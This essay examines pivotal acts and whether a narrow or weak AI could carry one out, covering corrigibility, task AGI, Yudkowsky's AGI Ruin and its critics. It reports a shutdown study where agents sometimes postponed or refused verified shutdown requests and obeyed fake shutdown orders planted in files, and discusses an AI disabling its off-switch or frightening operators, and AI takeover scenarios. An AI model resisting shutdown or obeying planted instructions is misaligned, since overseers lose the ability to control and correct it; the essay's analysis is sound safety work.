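The word "probably" in the rule matters because the least capable AI isn't always the easiest to align. An AI that knows an enormous amount about molecules and almost nothing about people may be safer than one that knows a moderate amount about both, even if the first is more capable by most measures. Developers who follow the rule have to ask which abilities an act requires and at what level.

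### Corrigibility

A task AGI also has to let people stop it and change it. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist. The simplest intervention is pressing a shutdown button, and it is hard to design an AI that cooperates even with that.

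Soares and colleagues want an AI that shuts down when asked, doesn't influence whether people ask, and passes the same behaviour on to any new systems it creates. An example with invented numbers shows how simple scoring rules fall short of this. An AI scores 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if its operators press a shutdown button first, which they will do with a probability of one half. Its expected score is 5 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables the button, so it disables the button. The developers might respond by awarding 20 points for being shut down, but then the AI does best by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. If they award exactly 10 points either way, the AI has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to put one on the next machine it builds.

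There has since been theoretical progress on this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes an earlier result, the off-switch game, in which an AI accepts shutdown because it wants to satisfy a human's preferences and is unsure what they are. But developers don't know how to make an AI want to satisfy those preferences. The paper offers a way to convert any goal into a version that accepts updates, which would avoid the problem if developers could reliably give an AI the converted goal.

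Yudkowsky wrote a longer list of such properties as part of a work of fiction. He explains in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that the list is for a "Bounded Thing" that carries out a single task or type of task without destroying the world. In *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a copy of the list with the surrounding passages, the main example is an animated broom told to fill a cauldron. The broom should treat a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron as no worse than 99.99%, or it will flood the workshop trying to make sure the cauldron is full. It should look for adequate solutions, not the best one. Its off-switch should also stop any other brooms it has animated.

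Several items are harder to achieve than they sound. An AI told to affect the world as little as possible might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, because a living patient would go on affecting the world. The fictional builders consider a working off-switch so basic that anyone who couldn't make one shouldn't build the machine at all, but real researchers are still publishing papers on the problem.

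### Breadth, level and goals

Whether this plan requires a superintelligence depends on what "superintelligence" means. The range of domains an AI can work in, its peak ability, and the scope of its goals are worth considering separately.

| System | Breadth | Peak level | Scope of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | One domain | Superhuman | Returns one prediction per request |
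| Task AGI that designs nanotechnology | General, but possibly weak on human minds | Far above human in engineering | Bounded tasks from its operators |
| AI that surpasses humans at everything | All domains | Superhuman in all of them | Could be anything |
| Sovereign | Could be anything | Could be anything | Long-term goals that it pursues on its own |

The last two rows describe different properties, although people often confuse them. "Surpasses humans at everything" describes an AI's abilities, and "sovereign" describes its goals. The AI that people fear most has both properties. But an AI could in principle surpass humans at everything and still wait for orders, and the AI with the office job is a sovereign with ordinary abilities. (In practice, MIRI thinks an ASI would very likely pursue goals of some kind, and so would not expect a superintelligent genie to stay obedient by default.)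 The scope of an AI's goals is also separate from how closely people supervise it. A task AGI might work alone for a month and still stop when the job is done.

The task AGI in the second row is clearly superhuman in engineering, because human engineers can't design machinery that scans a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it. It is also broader than a narrow AI such as a protein-structure predictor, which takes one kind of input and returns one kind of output. The AI in Arbital's upload example has to understand an instruction to build a brain scanner and then find a way to do it without simulating whole human brains as test cases. That takes physics, chemistry, computing, manufacturing and a lot of planning. Arbital says most interesting things require general cognitive capabilities, and this appears to be one of them.

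The same AI need not be an ASI in MIRI's "all capacities" sense. If its developers keep it from modelling human minds in detail, it will probably be worse than an ordinary person at negotiating, teaching or telling when somebody is lying. It would still be a superintelligence if the word means a machine far beyond the best human scientists. The plan does require a machine like that, for reasons covered in the separate argument against weaker systems.

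MIRI's plan therefore relies on an AI that is neither narrow nor superintelligent in the strict sense. The plan works only if developers can build such an AI and its abilities stay in that range.

### Can an AI master engineering without understanding people?

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* is the most developed proposal for a machine of this kind. A behaviourist genie understands material objects and technology extremely well, but is not allowed to model minds in more detail than a list of approved models permits. Without detailed models of its programmers, it would have trouble manipulating them. It would also be less likely to create conscious beings by accident while simulating people, or to improve itself, since self-improvement requires modelling an AI mind. Arbital describes it as one of fairly few open candidates for an AI that is safer because of its limits and still powerful enough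 to make a decisive difference.

Uneven abilities are not strange in themselves. Protein predictors work without any knowledge of people, and *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's notes on an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, acknowledges that AIs may have very different skill profiles.

According to the same notes, such profiles may not last, because some narrow skills can produce the others. An AI that is excellent at AI research could build whatever abilities it lacks. Arbital's *Limited AGI* adds that developers can't simply set a general AI's abilities to think about cars and planes at different levels, because it doesn't have a separate handmade module for each. Both abilities come from the same general machinery, and an ability to think about people may well come from it too.

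Developers would also have to define what counts as thinking about people. The restriction has to cover anything that humans partly affect, which on Earth includes the electricity supply and the contents of a chemistry journal. Arbital suggests that human monitors could approve each new topic, but this fails if the AI requests approval every second.

Current AI development makes the proposal harder still. Today's leading general systems are language models, which are trained first on vast amounts of human writing. They contain a great deal of information about people before anyone trains them to do engineering, which is almost the reverse of a behaviourist genie. Somebody could still build a general AI from data about the physical world, but that would mean giving up the method that has worked best.

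A commenter on Arbital's page raised two further objections. They wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety, and that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has a deeply worrying fault that will probably cause trouble some other way. The first objection is strong for companies that compete to sell AI, but weaker for a project that needs one job done and leads its rivals. The second seems right if the AI is safe because it is ignorant of people. MIRI would answer that safety shouldn't depend on this ignorance, because developers should align the system as well as they can and also limit it.

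### Would the limits hold?

More resources and ability help with almost any task, including a bounded one. An AI told to build a brain scanner could do it sooner with more computers, so its developers have to remove the incentive to acquire them. According to Arbital, this incentive will probably appear in many places. Arbital recommends building an AI that doesn't search for dangerous plans, rather than one that searches for them and then has to reject them.

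A reader of Bensinger's post asked whether developers who have worked hard on safety, but know of a leftover flaw that will show itself at a certain level of ability, could run the system well below that level. The answer was that they would probably be in a really bad state if they had to rely on this with their first AGI. A design that could work wouldn't try to find solutions its developers don't want. A system that tries to find them and fails because it has too little hardware becomes dangerous as soon as somebody misjudges how much is too little.

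Another reader doubted that intermediate levels of ability exist. This reader argued that nobody can build a "minimal" arithmetician, because anyone who understands arithmetic can build a perfect one, and that intelligence may be similar. AI models have since improved gradually over many versions, which is strong evidence against this view.

Checking what the AI is doing is a bigger problem for the plan. MIRI said in 2017 that developers would need to explain how their system allocates all of its AGI-grade computation, much as security engineers can explain why a program has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. If they can't, they can't know whether the AI is searching for ways around its limits. MIRI doubted that developers could gain this understanding of most kinds of AGI after building them, at least not without delays of several years.

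*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether AIs stop when people tell them to. It took records of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and gave the records to seven models to continue. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. None of the seven complied every time, and the highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set.

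The failures look more like excessive attachment to the task than self-preservation. One model, Kimi K3, checked a shutdown request, found it genuine, and still postponed shutting down, on the grounds that it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. When a request included a warning that the budget was nearly gone, Kimi hurried to apply its fix. In the tests based on real developers' sessions, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. All of the tasks were bounded, so giving an AI a bounded task does not by itself make it corrigible.

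An obedient AI also has to know whose orders to follow. In earlier runs without the signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of the requests on one set of tasks. With the check available, it complied every time on the same tasks. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually complied with the open requests, stopped for 26. A rival could easily sabotage a task AGI that halts whenever a file tells it to.

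These results are mildly encouraging for task AGI, since the best models nearly always stopped once they could verify the request. But the trials only tested whether a model would stop programming when asked. None of the models had a way to disable the shutdown mechanism, and none was close to being able to design nanotechnology, so the results are weak evidence of how an AI that could do both would behave.

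## Why do some researchers say no weak AI could do it?

Yudkowsky calls an AI passively safe if it could not cause a catastrophe even with terrible goals. A chess program is one example. If a passively safe AI could carry out a pivotal act, nobody would need to solve alignment first, but in *AGI Ruin* he argues that none could: "There are no pivotal weak acts." He compares an AI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the conditions that keep it from melting down.

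### The argument

Yudkowsky makes the argument in points 5 to 9 and 11 of a list of 43, without setting it out formally. As premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. A safe AI that leaves other projects free to build a lethal one does not prevent disaster.
2. An act that does prevent disaster has to stop every such project.
3. People cannot stop every project by themselves. If they could, they would not need to wait for AI.
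4. An AI that makes the difference must therefore be able to do something that people cannot.
5. An AI with that kind of ability could do enormous harm if its goals were wrong, so it is not passively safe.
6. Therefore, no passively safe AI can carry out a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky gives one example of a safe AI as a language model that improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thinks this would be cool, but that it would stop rival projects no better than the sponge would. He argues that even if somebody kept Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world, an open-source group would destroy it within a year.

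He still reasons this way about stopping every project. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he calls for an international treaty and argues that unlawful violence could not save the world. In his view, if one AI company closed, others would buy its chips, and shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

The argument is that people can't carry out a pivotal act without AI because those who want to stop dangerous AI projects face opponents who want to continue them and are about as capable. Yudkowsky infers that an AI that tips the balance must be able to do things its operators were not even close to working out themselves.

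He thinks such an AI would be dangerous for several reasons. The most direct is that a system able to overcome the resistance of every AI project on Earth could also do other things that people would resist. He adds that skills learned for one task carry over to others. For example, nobody can build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learns about driving works for both.

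He also does not think that developers could train the necessary ability by letting the AI fail a million times at a cheap, harmless task. A task on the scale of building nanotechnology would be too expensive to practise this way. The AI's abilities would therefore have to extend far beyond its training, and its good behaviour would have to extend just as far.

If this argument is right, a pivotal act may still be possible, but anyone who wants to use an AI for one must first make a dangerous AI behave well.

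### What "burn all GPUs" is for

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky shortens his GPU example to "burn all GPUs" and calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act takes. He thinks it would be a poor choice because the AI's machines would have to operate in the complicated open world, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align.

He had a political reason for choosing an act he doesn't favour. He believes every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable to discuss. If the example outrages somebody, he can truthfully answer that he isn't proposing it. One reader doubted that this would reassure people much, since the example is in effect an act of war.

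Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals, by asking how a given method would align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, because the system they describe either can't do anything that powerful or can but is no longer easy to align with that method.

However, if burning all GPUs takes more power than necessary, then showing that it requires a dangerous AI does not show that every pivotal act does. The argument therefore depends heavily on the overestimate being "mild". Yudkowsky says he has another act in mind that would be easier to align an AI for and just as unacceptable politically, but he doesn't say what it is, so other people can't check how much easier it is or whether it still needs a dangerous AI.

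### Does one act have to stop everyone?

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight researchers on Google DeepMind's alignment team rated each of Yudkowsky's points. The claim that an AI's abilities spread beyond the tasks developers want was among those they agreed with most, while the claim that somebody must carry out a pivotal act was among those they rejected most. They were divided on whether weak systems are enough and whether weak pivotal acts exist.

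Some of the disagreement came from the wording. One researcher agreed that there are no weak pivotal acts if the standard is to "prevent any other AGI from coming into existence", and another agreed if the act must be a single powerful move that changes the whole situation. The group thought the acute risk period had to be ended, but didn't assume that a few people would end it with one unilateral action. One member thought humans could end it by cooperating, perhaps with the help of narrow AI, without any AI needing dangerous abilities.

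Paul Christiano makes a similar objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks aligned AIs can reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. Since no single contribution has to be pivotal, an individual AI doesn't need to be able to overpower anybody.

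Under Arbital's definition, most of these contributions would not count as pivotal acts, because each adds a little to a large pool of efforts. Christiano could therefore accept that there are no weak pivotal acts and still deny that humanity needs a dangerous AI to survive. The claim that humanity needs one matters much more in practice, and the argument supports it only if small improvements can't add up to enough in time. Yudkowsky thinks they can't, because he expects the leading developer to have only months or a couple of years before others catch up. Christiano expects AIs to speed up alignment research greatly before they become catastrophically dangerous, which would give small improvements more time to add up.

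The forum writer lc, in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, argues that the framing leads people to overestimate how powerful an AI must be before it can help. That seems a fair complaint about how people read the list, although Yudkowsky did consider smaller contributions and judged them far too weak.

### Would people already have done it?

Yudkowsky reasons that because people can't carry out a pivotal act, an AI that could must be able to do things people couldn't work out. That doesn't follow, since people often know exactly how to do something but can't do it because it would take too long, cost too much or need more skilled workers than exist.

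Suppose that keeping dangerous projects stopped required a million trained auditors to read all the code running in every large data centre, and the world had only ten thousand. An AI no better than an average auditor, but cheap enough to run a million copies, would make the job possible without anyone needing a new idea.

AIs are already useful in roughly this way. lc wrote that AI models were much better than lc at security research, but that lc would have understood almost everything they did. The models can work all night and don't get bored, so by morning they had read a new application's entire source code and tested dozens of unusual cases.

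Arbital's fifty uploads point the same way. They are no cleverer than the researchers they were copied from, only much faster, so MIRI's side already accepts that speed alone can be enough. (The uploads don't show that a weak AI could do it, of course. Somebody needs a very capable AI to create them, and fifty people who think that fast are hardly harmless.)

The premise is stronger when the obstacle is people who oppose the act. In the auditing example, the data centres' owners have to let the auditors in, and hiring more cheap auditors won't make them do it. Cheap labour is also available to both sides. If an AI lets a safety-minded group do ten times as much work, rivals who rent the same AI can do ten times as much too. A faster or cheaper AI could still give one side the advantage if that side gets it much earlier, or if extra work helps people prevent dangerous projects more than it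 helps others hide them. Yudkowsky's list doesn't rule out either possibility.

By 2026, Yudkowsky was describing the obstacle somewhat differently. His treaty would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, which would require political will far more than any new invention. lc thinks existing governments could hold back dangerous AI for more than two years if they were serious. If so, they have not yet done it because they have not agreed to, and the argument that "if they could, they would have" is a poor guide to what they are able to do.

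### Would the AI have to be dangerous?

Christiano doubts that an AI would have to go far beyond its training. In his reply to point 11, he predicts that early powerful AIs will learn many small tasks that give quick feedback, and that people will combine these abilities in large collaborative projects. These projects would involve many humans at first and become more automated over time. In this scenario, nobody trains an AI on safe problems and then asks it to build nanotechnology in one attempt.

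lc judged in 2026 that this prediction had held up very well. Companies do train models on huge numbers of short tasks, and advances in science and engineering have come from people working closely with AIs. lc argues that this widens the range of safe pivotal acts, because humans oversee the work and the AI's jobs resemble its training. A reader replied that this assumes people will stay involved, although companies have strong reasons to take them out of the process as the AIs improve.

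Even if people do stay involved, the finished project may be dangerous, just as a series of individually harmless chemical steps can produce a poison. Christiano's reply makes it more plausible that people could notice a problem along the way, which is an advantage, but it doesn't make the combined system passively safe.

In *On AGI Ruin*, a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the danger might not have to be in the AI. Mowshowitz accepts most of Yudkowsky's argument and agrees that the humans and AI carrying out a pivotal act would be dangerous together. But he adds that human thinking is "not exactly safe" either, and that people might do the dangerous part themselves and leave the rest to the AI. For example, an AI that checks calculations for a weapons designer may be passively safe even though the designer is not.

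This possibility is a gap in the argument. Yudkowsky would say that if people could do the dangerous thinking, they wouldn't need the AI, but that again relies on the doubtful assumption that an AI can contribute only by thinking of things people couldn't. A team might be able to think of the plan and still need a weak AI to do ten years of routine work in a month, though nobody has shown that such a plan exists.

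lc also disputes how readily abilities spread from one domain to another. Whether they do matters a great deal for the prospects of narrow AI. The present argument needs only enough spread to make the AI dangerous, and an AI that can stop every AI project by force is dangerous without any further skills.

### Is the lack of a known example evidence?

Yudkowsky argues mainly that changing the world so much takes a lot of power, and that there was never any particular reason to expect an exception. As supporting evidence, he says that nobody has named a weak pivotal act, "and not for want of people looking for them".

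How strong it is depends on how likely people were to find and publish an example if one existed. Suppose that somebody starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a weak pivotal act exists. If an existing one would have become public 80% of the time, the failure to find one lowers that chance to about 17%. If it would have become public only 20% of the time, the chance falls just to 44%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

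Mowshowitz gives two reasons to think the real figure is low. A person with a good idea might keep quiet about it, and he says he would not write about one himself. The people searching also share blind spots, so a hundred failures may be little more evidence than ten. This is more likely because most of the searchers belonged to one small community.

Yudkowsky's unnamed act illustrates the first problem. He has written about the subject for years, yet he has kept the act he considers easiest out of public discussion. He doesn't claim that a weak AI could do it, but someone who thought of an act within a weak AI's abilities could easily have kept it private too.

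Christiano makes a related point about corrigibility. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a coherent formula for it, but he doesn't think their failure is much evidence on whether corrigible AI is possible, since society has spent very little effort on alignment so far. Even less effort has gone into the search for weak pivotal acts. That search provides some evidence that none exist, because several capable people badly wanted an example and didn't produce a convincing one, but it doesn't justify Yudkowsky's confidence that "nothing like that exists".

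### From a dangerous AI to a superintelligence

Suppose that all the premises are true. The conclusion is that the AI must be dangerous. Many readers take the argument to show something stronger, that a pivotal act requires an ASI. To reach that conclusion, they need another premise:

> Any AI that is capable enough to carry out a pivotal act surpasses humans in every domain.

Points 5 to 9 and 11 don't contain this premise. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists several conditions, any one of which is enough to make an AI dangerous. One is that it can design nanotechnology and has permission to build it. Another is that it can treat people as machinery to manipulate and has a way to communicate with them. MIRI's task AGI, which is brilliant at engineering but ignorant of people, meets the first condition without being an ASI.

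Abilities can carry over from one task to another, but that doesn't show that a dangerous AI must be an ASI either. Driving a red car is nearly the same task as driving a blue one, while designing a machine and calming a frightened crowd have much less in common. Someone would have to show that an AI with the abilities needed for a pivotal act would also have every other human ability at a superhuman level.

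Another way to fill the gap is to argue that AI won't stay at the intermediate level for long. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects gradual improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence, unless somebody interrupts the process. On this view, the hard part is stopping at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than humans.

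If that's right, developers who aim for a limited AI may well end up with an ASI. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that the act requires an ASI. A team that managed to stop in time could use the AI it had for the act.

### What happens after the act?

The best argument for the missing premise concerns what happens after the pivotal act. In the thread under a 2022 post by Andrew Critch, who opposes planning for pivotal acts, a commenter asked what a team should do once it has destroyed the world's GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy. If it could not defend itself, governments would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and carry on, in a world more hostile and more inclined to race than before.

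The commenter concluded that the AI would have to be able to defeat every country's armed forces. The team would then have to keep society from collapsing, either by governing or by getting existing governments to cooperate. An AI that was "freakishly skilled at designing nanomachines but nothing else" could not do this. An AI that could do it safely might not be much easier to build than a fully aligned superintelligence.

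One respondent agreed that destroying GPUs once would not be a pivotal act, since people could make new ones, but argued that the AI might not need military strength. Some acts might not anger governments at all, and others might be extremely hard to undo. The respondent said the specific suggestions were not meant to be realistic, only to show that there are other possibilities.

The first commenter was unconvinced. They argued that an AI that wins over the world's governments with propaganda is in effect running them, and that people would probably find a way around any lasting restriction on chips. They added that if the plan can work, someone should be able to name at least one version that looks realistic and doesn't need a fully aligned superintelligence.

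A reader of *AGI Ruin* raised much the same objection, arguing that burning all GPUs was too weak because the police would arrest the team, industry would replace the chips, and AI safety would become taboo. But Yudkowsky had said that his standard took into account how governments and everyone who would try to build new factories would react. By that standard, if a country such as Iceland carried out the act and somebody then bombed its AI project, the act would have failed.

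A defender of the plan argued that even this stricter version needs much less than a superintelligence that understands human values. The team could use its AI's engineering skill to move out of reach, if necessary to the Moon with ten years of supplies. The AI would have to reason about physics and machinery, but the defender said that none of the acts that seemed promising required it to model human beings.

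The critic had assumed that the AI would need to anticipate soldiers and politicians, but conceded that it might not if the team could really leave. The critic still doubted that the plan could work without uploads to carry on the research, and thought "melt the GPUs" was a very bad description of such an elaborate plan.

The defender can reasonably answer that the AI need not be good at everything, since it could remain ignorant of politics if it were even better at engineering. But an AI that can settle a research team on the Moon is not passively safe, so this answer does not help anyone who wants a weak AI. The argument from the aftermath therefore strengthens the case against weak pivotal acts more than the case for needing an ASI.

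Government backing might make the team's position easier. Yudkowsky said he could not see how this would realistically happen, but he found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore than to see how anyone would align the AI. A reader objected that larger countries would be tempted to seize the AI from a country that small. The reply was that Singapore would be a less attractive target if its ally could find and melt any object it chose. This answer again protects the team by giving the AI more destructive power.

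Christiano thinks governments would respond more strongly than Yudkowsky expects. A laboratory with enough power to control the world's computers could also dictate a new political order, so states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence and might well act first. He thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to succeed, even though the necessary policy would be an unusual achievement by historical standards.

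All of these difficulties are worst when the team acts against the will of governments. If the major powers agreed to an act and helped enforce it, neither the team nor its AI would have to defeat their armies or persuade their governments afterwards.

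## Could a narrow or weak AI be enough?

People have suggested several acts that a narrow or weak AI might perform. Each can be judged by whether it would stop every rival project, how long the effect would last, and whether the AI would need general ability or only skill at one thing.

Narrowness and weakness are different properties. An AI that could only design molecular machinery would be narrow, but somebody could use its designs to kill everyone, so it would not be passively safe. A general AI about as clever as an ordinary office worker would be fairly safe if only one copy existed, but might not be if there were enough copies. The Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people, control more resources, and defeat humanity if they acted together.

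Five of the suggested acts all run into trouble with at least one of the questions:

| Act | Would it stop every rival? | For how long? | Would the AI need general ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular machines that destroy AI chips | Yes, if they work as intended | While they keep working | Disputed |
| Uploading researchers | Not by itself | Depends on what the uploads do | Probably, to invent the scanner |
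| Persuading leaders to stop AI | Only if every relevant government agrees | While governments enforce it | Yes, including an understanding of people |
| Disabling rivals' computers with software | Probably not | Until the projects recover | Perhaps not |
| Microbes that ruin hardware | Probably not | Until somebody rebuilds industry | Perhaps no AI at all |

### Designing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is using machines to find and destroy every AI chip, and the dispute is over whether a narrow AI could design those machines. In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked how this task differs from predicting the shapes of proteins, which the narrow AI AlphaFold 2 already did very well. Yudkowsky didn't think the two tasks posed the same kinds of challenge. If they did, he replied, people could perhaps just use AlphaFold 3, which would be as safe as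 AlphaFold 2.

He gave his reasons in a later conversation, posted in February 2022. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed there that AlphaFold does only a small part of the work of inventing nanotechnology, which would take new abstract concepts. AlphaFold lacks these concepts and cannot invent or use them. Yudkowsky compared this to steam engines, which he said did not work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. The comparison is weaker than he makes it sound, since Thomas Newcomen's engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824.

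Ngo found the general point fairly persuasive, but he expected people to get more and more out of narrow systems by combining them. For example, if a narrow AI lacked enough simulated data to learn from, they could train another to produce it. Yudkowsky answered that real tests are expensive and accurate simulations are impossibly expensive, and that people with too few good samples to train the first AI also have too few to train the one that generates samples.

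Yudkowsky didn't rule out using a narrow AI. He wondered whether an AI could build nanotechnology somewhat as a beaver builds dams, using specialised skills, without being able to learn about everything else. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default", because nobody knew how to build such an AI and there were easier ways to get one that could build nanotechnology and also kill people. He counted an AI nanotechnology engineer that never learns enough to notice humans among the more plausible miracles that might save the world.

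A reader's comment under Ngo and Yudkowsky's first dialogue suggests that developers deliberately hide enough about the physical world and human biology that the AI couldn't plan a takeover, and use only answers they can check. That seems sensible for many tasks, but it is hard to apply to nanotechnology. The AI needs a lot of physics and chemistry to design anything, and the only complete test of a new kind of machine is to build it.

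Another variant makes the machines more selective. *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a forum question, asks why machines that attack only evil AGIs wouldn't count as a weak act, and whether the reason is that they are too active or illegal. The reason is instead that "weak" describes the AI that does the job, and selective machines are harder to design than indiscriminate ones because they also have to tell a dangerous AI from a harmless one, which researchers can't yet do reliably themselves.

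### Uploading researchers

Creating Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers would not by itself stop any rival. A defender of pivotal acts has proposed a version that might, in which thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers would monitor AI progress worldwide and intervene at a single laboratory before it did anything dangerous, making large-scale property destruction unnecessary.

The copies would certainly have time to notice things, but however quickly they thought, they would need legal authority or some kind of force to get into a locked data centre. The effect would last only as long as they had that authority or force.

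The proposal avoids superintelligence in one sense, since the uploads are human minds, but someone still has to invent the technology that makes them. One commenter suggested having a limited AGI build a separate system for copying living tissue, which people would test on animals and then use on humans. The AGI would then never have to handle a human mind, which removes one danger. But it would still be doing engineering far beyond human ability, so it would be neither weak nor very narrow.

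### Persuasion and monitoring

Ngo suggested two acts that depend on politics. An AI might help monitor AGI projects so thoroughly that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might supply arguments, demonstrations or proofs that frightened the people in charge into slowing AI down.

Yudkowsky rejected both ideas. He thought that countries would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how spread. He also questioned why monitoring required an AI, since people could start it without one. He equated making the arguments compelling enough with superhuman manipulation, which he called just about the worst domain for trying to align an AI.

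The reply about persuasion does not cover every case. An AI could take control of a test network while a minister watches, and the minister's own engineers could confirm what happened. This would not involve manipulating the minister, and the AI would need no special insight into ministers. The demonstration might not change anyone's mind, and Yudkowsky is right that an AI that could guarantee a change of mind would be dangerous. A commenter elsewhere also objected that a media campaign in the United States is unlikely to shut down a state-backed programme in China.

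*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a theorem-proving AI to fund an organisation that watches for dangerous research, which raises Yudkowsky's question about what the AI is for. The post estimates the yearly budgets of the NSA and CIA at about $10 billion and $15 billion, and says one of the richest people in the world could fund something similar for years. When a reader suggested finding such a backer, azsantosk, who wrote the post, agreed that this was perhaps the most likely route and that it could begin immediately, without AI. azsantosk also admits to having thought much less about how to stop the research once the organisation had found it, which is the part that would make the act pivotal.

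If persuasion did work, the result would probably be government control of AI chips, and better software would weaken that control. Ngo cited an estimate that software improvements had made AI 44 times more efficient over seven years. At that rate, a project that needed 10,000 chips at the start of a ban would need about 230 after seven years and about five after fourteen. Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could keep something like nuclear weapons locked up through seven years of such progress. He doubted that AGI would be like nuclear weapons, because governments would keep wanting to make it more powerful. He compared it to a bomb that produces larger "streams of gold" as people turn up a dial, until the atmosphere catches fire at some unmarked setting.

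### Sabotage by software

An AI that disabled rival projects' computers could in principle be quite narrow, since it would need to understand little besides software. But it would have difficulty reaching every project. A forum commenter who seems to have worked on hardware and software systems pointed out that careful organisations isolate important machines, run their own versions of common programs, and keep backups and spare parts off the network. The commenter cited Stuxnet, a program that states are widely thought to have written to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges. Although it targeted one known type of equipment, it destroyed perhaps only a tenth of the centrifuges, by the best estimate the commenter knew of.

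The sabotage must stop every project, so even very good odds against each one are not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 projects could build a lethal AI and that the sabotage has a 95% chance of disabling each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Even with a 99% chance against each project, the chance of disabling them all is only about 61%. Projects that lost their data or some of their chips would start again with better security, so somebody would have to keep repeating the sabotage for as long as the danger lasted.

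It's also doubtful that the AI would be safe. Another commenter observed that an AI able to disrupt every other laboratory's plans should also be able to disrupt its owners' plans, and could surely take over the data centre it runs in. An AI that could get into only the badly defended projects might be safe enough, but the team most needs to stop the better-defended ones.

### Microbes that ruin hardware

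In a question on LessWrong's list of posts about pivotal acts, a user called doomyeser proposed releasing microbes that break down the materials in computer hardware. Doomyeser wrote that this would probably kill a lot of people and that they weren't advocating it. They offered it only as a counterexample to Yudkowsky, because it might need no AI and would leave some people alive, such as isolated tribes that don't depend on metal.

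The post does find a weak spot in the argument. Much of the difficulty of Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" comes from having to destroy nothing else. An act that destroys GPUs along with many other things could be much easier.

Commenters answered that making such bacteria would still be far beyond anyone's abilities. Known bacteria damage metal slowly and under particular conditions, but these would have to thrive everywhere and keep damaging metal as they evolved. If they attacked only one metal, people could still build computers out of something else, and if they attacked all metals, they would also attack the ones that living things need and might well kill everybody.

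Somebody also remarked that if the collapse of civilisation is acceptable, a large enough asteroid would do just as well. The comparison helps explain why the proposal fails even if it is feasible. Collapse wouldn't make a good long-term future much more likely. If the survivors never rebuilt an industrial society, humanity would have lost most of what it could have achieved. If they did rebuild one, their descendants would face the same problem with AI, presumably still without having solved alignment.

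### Would even a superintelligence be able to do it?

The commenter who discussed Stuxnet also argued, more broadly, that time and materials limit pivotal acts more than intelligence does. In the commenter's own projects, thinking of a solution took less than 1% of the engineering effort. The rest went into building something, finding out why it didn't work, and building it again.

A superintelligence could shorten this process, but it would begin with the world's existing factories. Ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times, and some took a year or more during the chip shortage. A finished chip took about 14 to 24 weeks to make, even in a factory that already made that kind. No factory ran entirely without people or could switch to an unfamiliar product without somebody changing the machinery. Simulations couldn't prevent every mistake, because physics is incomplete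 and human contractors sometimes connect the wrong wires. Six rounds of building and fixing at 15 weeks each would take 90 weeks, most of the two years Yudkowsky allowed in his best case.

A reply to the comment compared advanced nanotechnology to life. Living things copy themselves from cheap, common ingredients, so if the machines did the same, the team would have to build only one. If each machine made one copy of itself a day, there would be about a trillion after 40 days. The commenter agreed that this would be very elegant, but pointed out that somebody would still have to build the first machine, and that a machine able to follow complicated instructions would be far more complex than anything laboratories could make.

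A third participant noted that much of the comment concerned how to hide a huge project from one's own government, which wouldn't matter if the government ran the project. This seems right, and a state could also provide factories, suppliers and legal permission. A country with a moderately capable AI might therefore complete a project that a small company with a much better AI could not.

The commenter recognised that the physical limits apply to hostile AIs as well. If a superintelligence needs years to build the tools for taking over the world, then a careless rival's superintelligence does too, and the team has longer to act. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt plans in which a sufficiently clever AI solves everything within weeks, but not a reason to think that humanity is doomed. The case against relying on a weak AI still stands, because such an AI would face the same delays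 with poorer designs.

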